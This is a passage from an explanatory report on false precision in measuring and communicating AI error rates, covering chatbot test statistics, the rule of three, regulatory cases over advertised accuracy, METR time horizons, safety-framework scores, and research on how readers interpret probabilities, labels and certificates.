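If the judge catches 80% of the serious errors, the council's 2.0% could mean any of the following:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Likely false alarms among the 12 flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 99.5% | 1.9% | 3 |
| 99% | 1.3% | 6 |
| 98% | 0% | 12 |

Even a judge with a specificity of 98% would flag about 12 of the 600 answers if all of them were acceptable. The estimate falls from the council's threshold to zero across a range of specificities that most people would round to "about 99%".

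The council would struggle to measure specificity precisely enough. Suppose officers find 200 acceptable answers and the judge passes 198 of them. The measured specificity is 99%, with a 95% interval from 96.4% to 99.7%. If specificity is 99.7%, the chatbot's estimated failure rate is 2.2%. If it is below 98%, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which means either that the assumed specificity is too low or that the judge, by chance, made unusually few mistakes in this test. Even if the council knew that sensitivity was exactly 80% and specificity exactly 99%, the random choice of questions would still leave a range of 0.2% to 3.1% for the failure rate.

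Reading the flagged answers is a better remedy than correcting the total. If the officers confirm all 12, there are no false alarms, and if the judge misses one serious error in five, the true rate is about 2.5%. That leaves uncertainty about the 588 answers the judge passed. At three minutes each, an officer would need about 29 hours to read them all. This is tedious, but it is a small effort for a decision worth tens of thousands of pounds a month. It would also make the judge's error rates irrelevant to this test, although the officers would make mistakes of their own.

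### Changes that no interval covers

A 95% interval describes what would happen if the council repeated the same test on the same chatbot. It doesn't account for residents asking different questions than the officers did, or for a provider replacing the underlying model in June. New benefit rates each April can also make a correct answer wrong, even if the software hasn't changed.

None of this has a standard formula. The council could widen the interval by judgement, but readers might then mistake what is partly a guess for a calculation. It is probably clearer to print the calculated interval with the date, the product version and the source of the questions, and to repeat the test when any of these changes.

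### Tests with no failures

A clean result invites the most false precision, because "0%" looks like a measurement of perfection. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials with no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result. For small rates the answer is close to

p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A pilot with 100 good answers and no bad ones is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, which is too high for the council. A pilot with 600 good answers and no bad ones would lower the limit to 0.5%, only just enough for the medicines helpline. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3.

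The rule helps in judging the claims in the best-known American enforcement case about AI error rates. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical notes and summaries for hospitals. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same number. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as true. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company and called the rates "likely inaccurate".

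By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases with no severe hallucinations, and somebody has to judge each case correctly. At three minutes a case, that is 15,000 hours, or roughly eight years' work for one person. If the checkers catch only half of the severe hallucinations, the number of cases needed doubles.

Pieces did have enough output to draw such a sample from. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, and that at least four large Texas hospitals used its products. The 5.4 million figure doesn't show how many summaries were checked, though. The meaning of the error rate also depends on its unit. If the rate were per statement and a summary contained 20 statements, 1 in 100,000 would mean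 a severe hallucination in about one summary in 5,000.

Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the settlement requires Pieces to clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG over Product Safety* adds that Pieces must disclose in its marketing any known risk of error and how it calculates the metrics.

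Pieces denies wrongdoing and maintains that it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can rescind it after one if the company asks. It involved no payment, and no court ruled on the figures, so the case doesn't establish the true rate. In light of the dispute, hospitals could reasonably ask any supplier with a similar claim how many cases people checked, what counted as severe, and who decided.

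In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, finalised an order against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. This is similar to counting ten wordings of one question as ten questions.

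In a case settled the same year, the FTC challenged Workado's claim that its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC cited a test that found 53% accuracy on general writing, a gap too large to be a matter of precision. It alleged that the company had built the tool on academic writing but sold it for other kinds of writing too. The FTC's order requires reliable evidence for future accuracy claims, but a company with good evidence for "about 90%" could still print "91.37%" without saying anything false.

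### Capability measured in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports capability in an easily understood unit: the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs each model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

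The hours measure how difficult the tasks are, but many readers mistake them for how long a model can work unsupervised. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November, and uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the headline results that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

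Earlier results show how wide the intervals can be. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher who quoted those figures in a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026) had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few very long tasks to measure such models well, and it labelled estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

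METR prints the intervals on its chart, so the false precision mostly comes later, when someone copies "4 hours 49 minutes" onto a slide without the interval.

The intervals also leave out uncertainty about human task times and choices in the analysis. METR's formula treats the human time for each task as known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

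Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change the growth rate. This is good for forecasters and for METR, whose main interest was the trend, but a deployer choosing a system this month needs to know the horizons themselves.

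### Success half the time

Even if METR knew a model's horizon to the minute, it would still be the length of task the model completes half the time. A 50% success rate is useful when checking is quick and failure is harmless. If a programmer needs an hour for a task and five minutes to check the AI's attempt, handing the task over saves 25 minutes on average, even if half the attempts fail. If checking takes 40 minutes, handing it over adds 10 minutes on average. A resident who asks about housing benefit usually can't check the answer at all, and the council's 2.5% failure threshold requires the chatbot to succeed 97.5% of the time.

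An average success rate of 50% also hides which tasks the model fails. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A deployer could have automated work that resembled the first third but should not have used the model for work that resembled the second.

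Horizons for higher success rates are much shorter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. METR derives such figures from the same fitted curve:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two published horizons imply a β of about 0.81, which gives a 98% horizon of about 70 seconds. That figure means very little. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so results on tasks the model mostly fails help determine its estimated reliability on tasks it mostly passes. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that even the 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude, because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty.

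METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, the same number needed under the rule of three to show a failure rate below 1%. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Horizons also depend on the type of task. METR's note in January reported that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through screens, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. OpenAI's figures on its own research staff's use of coding agents, published in *Research acceleration* (2026), also vary by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours without help in October, up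 from 23% in March. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with METR's chart. At 80% success, the time horizons Naam extrapolates from METR are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These multiples are more exact than the evidence supports, because Naam estimated the METR side from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and some tasks that staff gave the agents may have been impossible. A gap this large would remain even after substantial correction, though, and it is far larger than any difference between two products on a deployer's shortlist.

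### Digits from weighted judgements

Scores based only on opinion can still have decimal places. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated the documents in which 12 AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Researchers scored each company on 65 criteria, choosing from 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%, and combined the scores using weights that reflect their view of each criterion's importance.

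In one case, they judged one part at 90% and another at 0%, with weights of 85 and 15:

0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 0% = 76.5%

The published score was 77%, which no rater could have chosen because the scale has nothing between 75 and 90. If the rater had rated the first part one step lower or higher, the score would have been 64% or 85%. The second digit comes from the multiplication and gives no information about the company.

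The same thing affects rankings. Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, with four areas weighted equally. Meta was ahead in three areas and behind in risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring. If risk treatment counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, though it considered more than the companies' frameworks.

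Some comparisons in the table are much more robust. Anthropic scored higher than Cohere in all four areas, so no choice of weights for those areas could put Cohere ahead. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable raters could disagree, and they publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can test the effect of changing them. A buyer with a supplier scorecard can do the same in a spreadsheet by moving each doubtful score one step and trying a second set of weights. If a different supplier then comes out ahead, the totals are not enough to decide between them.

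### Unwarranted certainty and empty caution

The economist Charles Manski has spent years criticising false precision in government. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) discusses the official forecast that the American health reform of 2010 would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The forecast was a single number, although it depended on how millions of employers, patients and insurers would respond to a complicated law. Manski wanted the forecasters to publish a range.

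Manski argues that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. Analysts can always get a more precise answer by assuming more. The council could assume that its judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and report a rate of 1.3%. If it assumes only that sensitivity is at least 70% and specificity at least 98%, the same 12 flags imply a rate from 0% to 2.9%, before allowing for chance. Fewer people would dispute this range because it rests on weaker assumptions.

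Decision-makers see fewer options when they are given a single number instead of a range. A council that believes the rate is 2.0% will either launch the chatbot or not. If it knows the rate could be 1% or 3%, it might send a fifth of its enquiries to the chatbot for three months and keep officers on the rest, which limits the loss and produces better evidence. Manski recommends this kind of diversification when the best policy is uncertain. Officials often reply that decision-makers want one number and will ignore a range. They may be right that decision-makers want one number, and experiments have tested whether readers trust a source less when it states uncertainty.

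Cautious statements can also be too vague to test. "The chatbot is generally reliable, although errors may occur" is compatible with any failure rate a council is likely to see. Stelling and colleagues found many such statements in the safety frameworks. Companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps or would take them "as appropriate", and defined unacceptable risks with words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept such a commitment.

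The law can give companies a reason to be vague. California allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI developer violates its own framework, so a specific promise exposes the developer to penalties that a vague one may not. A supplier that advertises "highly accurate" notes gives an attorney general less to investigate than one that advertises an error rate of 1 in 100,000. Texas's agreement with Pieces reduces this incentive a little, because it requires the company to disclose known risks of error as well as explain its metrics, but a competitor not bound by the agreement could stop publishing numbers.

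A range avoids both faults if it is narrow enough for evidence to prove it wrong. The council could write, "In the version we tested in May, we estimate that between 1% and 4% of answers to questions like these are seriously wrong. We will check 500 real conversations every three months." If officers then found 40 serious errors in the first 500 conversations, the estimate would clearly not hold for the live service, and the council would have a reason to suspend it.

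## How non-specialists read risk information

A council can avoid false precision by reporting that "between 1% and 4% of answers are seriously wrong", but a councillor may still misread, disbelieve or ignore the statement. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people read statements like this. Most concern climate reports, medical tests or official statistics, and most participants were students, patients or members of the public.

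The experiments also measure different things: whether readers can say what a figure means (understanding), whether they believe the figure or the people who produced it (trust), and how much extra they would spend on a product because of it (willingness to pay). None of these shows that people make better decisions. For example, a label that persuades the council to buy a chatbot with a 6% failure rate increases trust and sales but leads to a worse decision.

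### Probability words

A provider might write that its chatbot is "very unlikely" to give a seriously wrong answer. Much of the evidence on such phrases comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments and officially defines its probability words. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

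Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers from a university community 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the writers meant by phrases such as "very unlikely". Some volunteers saw only the phrases, some could also open the official table of probability ranges, and some saw the range next to the phrase. Among those who didn't see the range in the sentence, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the official maximum. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. People generally read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

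Printing the official range in the sentence cut the share of estimates outside it from 53% to 41%. The median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, which was still too high. According to Fordham University, Budescu's larger 2014 study found the same pattern among more than 11,000 people in 24 countries. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%. For the most extreme words, adding the range doubled the share of readings that matched the official meaning.

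One reason so many people strayed from the IPCC's ranges, even with the ranges in front of them, may be that the ranges overlap, since anything above 90% is also above 66%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the scale that American intelligence agencies use, which has no overlaps. Their 924 participants, about half of them Australian, gave a range for each phrase, and the researchers measured how far it overlapped with the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

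| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% |
| The word and a link to the official table | 39% |
| The word and a pop-up with the range | 40% |
| The word followed by the range in brackets | 66% |

Only about half of the people given a link or a pop-up used it even once. Many buyers will probably miss definitions that a provider puts in an appendix.

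Buyers may also define a term such as "very unlikely" differently. On the IPCC's scale, a serious error that occurs 2.0% of the time is "very unlikely". On the American intelligence scale, "very unlikely" starts at 5%, so 2.0% falls into the category below, "almost no chance". In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built new scales from the meanings people already give the words. People understood these better than the official scales of the IPCC and of American and British intelligence.

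"Very unlikely" is too imprecise to guide the council's decision, even for a reader who knows that the IPCC defines it as a probability below 10%. A failure rate in that range could mean up to 4,000 seriously wrong answers a month. The benefits chatbot gains the council £16,000 a month at a 2.0% failure rate, but would lose it £208,000 a month at 9%.

The choice of phrase can also change a decision when the probability stays the same. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would work as when this was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given both phrases the same numerical probability. Wording can also affect trust. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 4,000 UK residents, in which some of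 the IPCC's terms made people think scientists were divided. A supplier can therefore influence buyers through its choice of words without misstating any probability.

### Percentages and counts

Numbers can confuse people too, especially conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one thing if another is true. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes how researchers asked 24 experienced doctors about a screening programme for colon cancer. In the example, 0.3% of people have the disease, and the test detects it in 50% of them and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. The doctors had to say how likely it is that a person who tests positive has cancer. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and the correct answer is about 5%.

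Natural frequencies present the same facts as counts within one stated group. Out of 10,000 people, 30 have the cancer, and 15 of those test positive. Of the 9,970 who don't have it, about 300 also test positive. So about 15 of the 315 people who test positive have the cancer. When another 24 doctors received the information as counts, 16 got the answer right. *Communicating study results to our patients* reports that 1 of the 24 doctors who received probabilities got it right.

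Managers face the same kind of problem when an automated judge monitors a chatbot. Suppose 2% of the answers are seriously wrong, and the judge catches 80% of these and passes 99% of the acceptable answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are seriously wrong and the judge flags 16 of them. It also flags about 10 of the 980 acceptable ones, so about 10 of its 26 flags are false alarms. A manager who hears "99%" may instead assume that nearly every flagged answer is bad.

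The benefit of natural frequencies is well established, but many people still struggle with them. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined 90 results from 30 papers and found that people did better on average with natural frequencies than with probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, give that analysis's success rates as 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. In their own study, many people given natural frequencies converted them back into probabilities before calculating, which made the problem hard again.

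Health professionals also do better with counts, or natural frequencies. The review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* found five studies in which natural frequencies led to more accurate estimates, three of them randomised trials. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram means from conditional probabilities, but 87% could after learning to convert them into natural frequencies.

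These experiments mostly test whether readers can do a calculation. Deployers don't need to do it, because the evaluator can do it for them and report that "10 of the 26 flagged answers were acceptable". The doctors' mistakes are a good reason for even highly educated deployers to ask for that sentence.

### The chatbot's failure rate in other formats

Natural frequencies probably help less with a single rate, because the reader has no other rates to combine it with. "2.0%" and "2 in 100 answers" are equally easy to calculate with, but the format still affects what a reader notices.

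| Format | What it brings out | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | How the chatbot compares with a rival or with the 2.5% threshold | What the percentage is a share of |
| 2 in 100 answers | That the rate is per answer, not per resident | That the test had 600 questions and an automated judge marked it |
| 800 a month | How many mistakes residents and staff will have to deal with | The other 39,200 answers, and the assumption that residents ask questions like those in the test |

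If 2 in 100 answers are seriously wrong, a reader who takes the figure to mean 2 in 100 residents would underestimate how many people get a wrong answer, because a resident may ask several questions. If errors are independent, someone who asks ten questions has an 18% chance of getting at least one seriously wrong answer.

"800 wrong answers a month" makes the problem concrete, but the figure depends on the council's size as well as the chatbot's quality. A smaller council with 4,000 enquiries would get 80 wrong answers a month from the same product, and a councillor who compared the two totals might think the smaller council had bought a better chatbot. The figure also looks like a count of real mistakes, but it is projected from 12 test answers.

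Some readers notice this problem themselves. In *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information*, many Australian consumers preferred counts to percentages in medicine leaflets and wanted to know how many people had taken part in the tests. One doubted that results from a group of 1,000 people applied to millions of users. A councillor could reasonably have the same doubt about applying results from 600 questions to 40,000 enquiries.

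A comparison can mislead even when readers understand it. Suppose a provider's chatbot gives 12 seriously wrong answers to 600 questions and a rival gives 24. The provider could advertise a relative reduction, "half as many serious errors", or an absolute one, "2 fewer serious errors in every 100 answers". *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format* summarises a review of research on health professionals, policymakers and consumers, who understood both kinds of reduction equally well but found relative ones larger and more persuasive. A buyer can therefore pass a comprehension test on both claims and still pay more after reading the relative one.

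Few of these studies examine the decisions readers go on to make. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) ran a randomised trial of how different formats affect decisions about taking statins, which lower cholesterol. They concluded that natural frequencies were probably the best way to show a treatment's effects. But someone deciding about statins weighs a risk to their own health, while a council officer weighs other people's losses against a budget.

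For the chatbot, two sentences can combine the formats: "The judge marked 12 of 600 test answers, or 2 in 100, as seriously wrong. At 40,000 enquiries a month, the same rate would mean about 800 seriously wrong answers." This takes little more space than using one format alone.

### Ranges and trust

Officials who prefer a single number often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce people's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of how admitting uncertainty affects trust, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In one version of the first experiment, everyone read that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. One group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Another also read that there was some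 uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

Averaged over this and two other topics, trust in the number was 4.52 on a seven-point scale when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Across all four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague sentence by 0.55. The vague sentence also lowered trust in the source (by 0.21), but the range had no clear effect on it. BBC readers who saw an unemployment rate of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but did not trust it measurably less.

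*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated an earlier comparison between giving a range and saying vaguely that a number is uncertain, using Covid statistics and 10,519 people in 12 countries. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the vague sentence by 0.26. Only the vague sentence reduced trust in the source. In a further study of 2,309 people in the UK, a range had no significant effect on trust in either the number or its source, whether the number was a current figure or a forecast.

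The replication is large, but several of its researchers had worked on the original. Kerr and colleagues also cite a conflicting result from an experiment on forecasts of Covid deaths, in which people who saw a range expressed less trust in scientists generally. Still, the typical loss of trust from giving a range is too small to be a good reason to leave it out. Sentences such as "errors may occur" are more worth avoiding, because they reduce trust more and give the reader less information.

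Trust may also have held up partly because readers paid little attention to the ranges. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, making the range up to four times as wide made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. In Kerr and colleagues' UK study, people who saw a range didn't think the number was any more uncertain than people who saw no range. But Budescu and colleagues' volunteers gave narrower ranges of their own when the printed range was narrower. They only had to say what the writers meant, though, which is easier than judging whether a range is wide enough to matter.

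The width of the range matters to the council because a wide range can include the 2.5% threshold. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that their participants lacked the context to tell a large range from a small one. Printing "we lose money above 2.5%" next to the range would provide that context and probably help councillors more than an explanation of confidence intervals. It would be correct for them to trust the 2.0% figure less as a result.

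### Labels and model cards

Many buyers will see a certification label before any number. Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about certification labels for AI and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 more. Labels increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, particularly when the stakes were high. The interviewees thought labels could ease concerns about data protection, but concerns about a system's performance were harder to address.

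These results show that labels are persuasive, but not that they lead people to better systems. The participants had no way to find out whether a system deserved its label, so a label on a poor system might have raised trust just as much.

People can also infer things from a label that the label doesn't cover. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 online participants guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read the "trustworthy" version saw the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, although guidelines for trustworthy AI are not evidence that a car is easy to use. The two groups' judgements about specific driving scenarios did not differ significantly.

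Some interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) worried that technical metrics on an AI label would overwhelm users or fail to interest them. Interviewees also disagreed about whether companies should be able to label their own products, and one wanted a central body to issue the labels.

Researchers know more about how labels affect purchases of connected devices, such as security cameras and smart televisions. Shane Johnson and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between devices with different prices, functions and security labels. People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they were willing to pay as much for security as for premium functions. The choices were hypothetical, and people may spend less freely with their own money.

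People who understand a label don't always act on it. Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) tested individual statements from security and privacy labels on 1,371 online participants. People generally recognised which statements meant more risk, but their willingness to buy didn't always match their view of the risk, sometimes because they expected the safer device to be less convenient. A council might likewise understand that officers' checks make a chatbot safer but still reject the checks because they slow the service down.

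A model card is a short document that describes a model, its intended uses and its test results. Crisan and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people to think aloud as they used standard and interactive cards. Some were experts in machine learning or AI ethics. The others were analysts who used models at work but weren't experts in them, so they were more like deployers than most participants in label experiments are. The researchers found that non-experts needed careful design and guidance to make sense of a card, and that interactive features could help. The study collected participants' comments and reactions, so it can't show whether a better card leads an organisation to choose a better model.

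### From individual readers to organisations

Studies of professionals suggest that organisations often fail to correct an individual's misreading of risk, even though they have advantages over a patient with a leaflet. An organisation can hire a statistician, discuss a purchase over several meetings and ask the provider for more data, and its staff will have to answer for the outcome.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. A group of 775 people from an online work platform took one of the same surveys and was about as overconfident, even though officials have strong professional reasons to judge uncertainty well. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance. The officials answered quickly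 and alone, so the results reflect first reactions rather than considered decisions. But the study cites research in which individual biases persisted in groups, and notes that discussion can suppress dissent or push members towards more extreme views. A panel therefore offers little protection if all its members have read the same misleading summary.

Another experiment, reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), tested whether national security officials would make different decisions if they read probabilities as numbers instead of words. The 407 officials read invented scenarios, such as a plan to rescue hostages, with probabilities given either in words, such as "likely", or as numbers, such as 65%. Among the 199 officials who saw only the rescue plan, those given numbers supported it less than those given words (an average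 of 4.52 versus 5.33 on a seven-point scale) and were more in favor of waiting for more information (4.11 versus 3.14). The other 208 officials saw several scenarios. Numbers also lowered their support for the same version of the rescue plan, but had no significant effect overall.

This is evidence against the fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless. But part of the extra caution may come from how people interpret "likely". Wintle and colleagues' participants took it to mean about 75% on average, so officials who read "65%" may have thought the plan had a lower chance of success than officials who read "likely" did. The experiment also can't show whether caution was the better choice, because the scenarios had no correct answer.

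Friedman and colleagues found that participants who estimated probabilities in numbers were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of words, especially if they were poor at estimating. A council that asks its managers to estimate the share of errors residents will catch should therefore compare those estimates with the actual share and tell the managers how far off they were.

Findings from one audience don't always hold for another. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues showed policymakers the same forecasts in three formats (*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*). There were 217 participants, more than half of them negotiators, according to Todesco's summary for Bocconi University. The policymakers barely changed their existing beliefs, but they moved further when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as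 a statistical range. Business students moved closer to the forecasts than the policymakers did, and the format made no difference to them. A provider that tested its safety summary only on students could wrongly conclude that the format doesn't matter to officials.

Some organisations have made lasting changes to how they communicate risk. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers next to its probability words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first, partly because the numbers might look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the practice. The unit's manager reported that people paid more attention to the judgements in its reports. This is one manager's account of one unit, but it covers years of real work, while most of the experiments lasted a few minutes.

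There is less research on managers than on patients. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* identified 78 strategies, but the studies behind them were most often descriptive. None of the experiments above tested whether procurement staff who were given AI test results chose the right product. The evidence for printing ranges next to words, or counts next to percentages, therefore comes from what other readers understood.

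Accountability could also work against good decisions. An officer who has to defend a purchase has reason to read the evidence closely, but also to prefer a well-known label, which is easier to point to if something goes wrong. The public agencies that Kuehnert and colleagues studied relied on general certificates, although they often had no performance results to read instead.

A trial with real buyers could measure which effect is stronger. Researchers could give procurement panels the same fictional chatbots, with costs and losses that make one of them the best choice, and vary only the format of the test results. They could then measure decision quality directly by counting how many panels pick the best chatbot. Some panels should also see a well-known label on the worst chatbot, to test whether they still read the results.

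## Certificates, assurance levels and insurance

Until somebody runs such a trial, buyers have to judge how much weight a certificate deserves. A certificate is a statement by a body other than the buyer that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. It is an attractive substitute for test results for a deployer with little time and no statistician, but its value depends on what the certifier checked and how thoroughly.

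### What a certifier has checked

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires an organisation to have a policy on AI, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor confirms this, typically with a full audit every three years and smaller ones in between. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate for anything the organisation sells. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, class the standard with tools that organisations use mainly to govern themselves.

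Good management probably leads to fewer faults, but a management certificate is weak evidence of any particular safeguard. The equivalent standard in computer security is ISO/IEC 27001. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, instead certifies that an organisation has five kinds of basic technical protection against common internet attacks. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the British technology department (DSIT), surveyed 53 organisations that had the ISO certificate but not the government one, and 42% of them said they had only some of the protections.

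A conformity assessment is a check that a product meets requirements, often legal ones. The EU AI Act requires one for high-risk systems.

An assurance level shows how thoroughly someone checked a claim. Cyber Essentials has two levels with the same technical requirements. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also examines a sample of the organisation's systems. The Plus certificate gives buyers better evidence, but a company that holds it may be no better protected than one with the basic certificate.

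A product can come with all of these and still have a failure rate that the buyer doesn't know. Suppose a city in the EU is considering a version of the benefits chatbot that also recommends whether to approve an application. The provider supplies three documents, all of them accurate:

| Document | What somebody checked | What the city still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The provider has a procedure for managing AI risks and follows it | Whether the procedure produced a chatbot with few serious errors |
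| EU declaration of conformity | The product meets the Act's requirements, and its recommendations matched caseworkers' decisions in 94% of 1,000 past applications | How many of the mismatches were serious, and whether this city's applications are similar |
| Low-level assurance report on the underlying model | Auditors spent three weeks looking for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and found none | Anything about benefits |

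If the caseworkers were always right, the chatbot got 6% of the past applications wrong. Its serious-error rate was then 1% if one in six of those mistakes was serious, and 6% if they all were. With the same traffic and costs as the council in the earlier example, the city would gain £48,000 a month at 1% and lose £112,000 a month at 6%. The city can't tell from the three documents which to expect.

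### The EU AI Act

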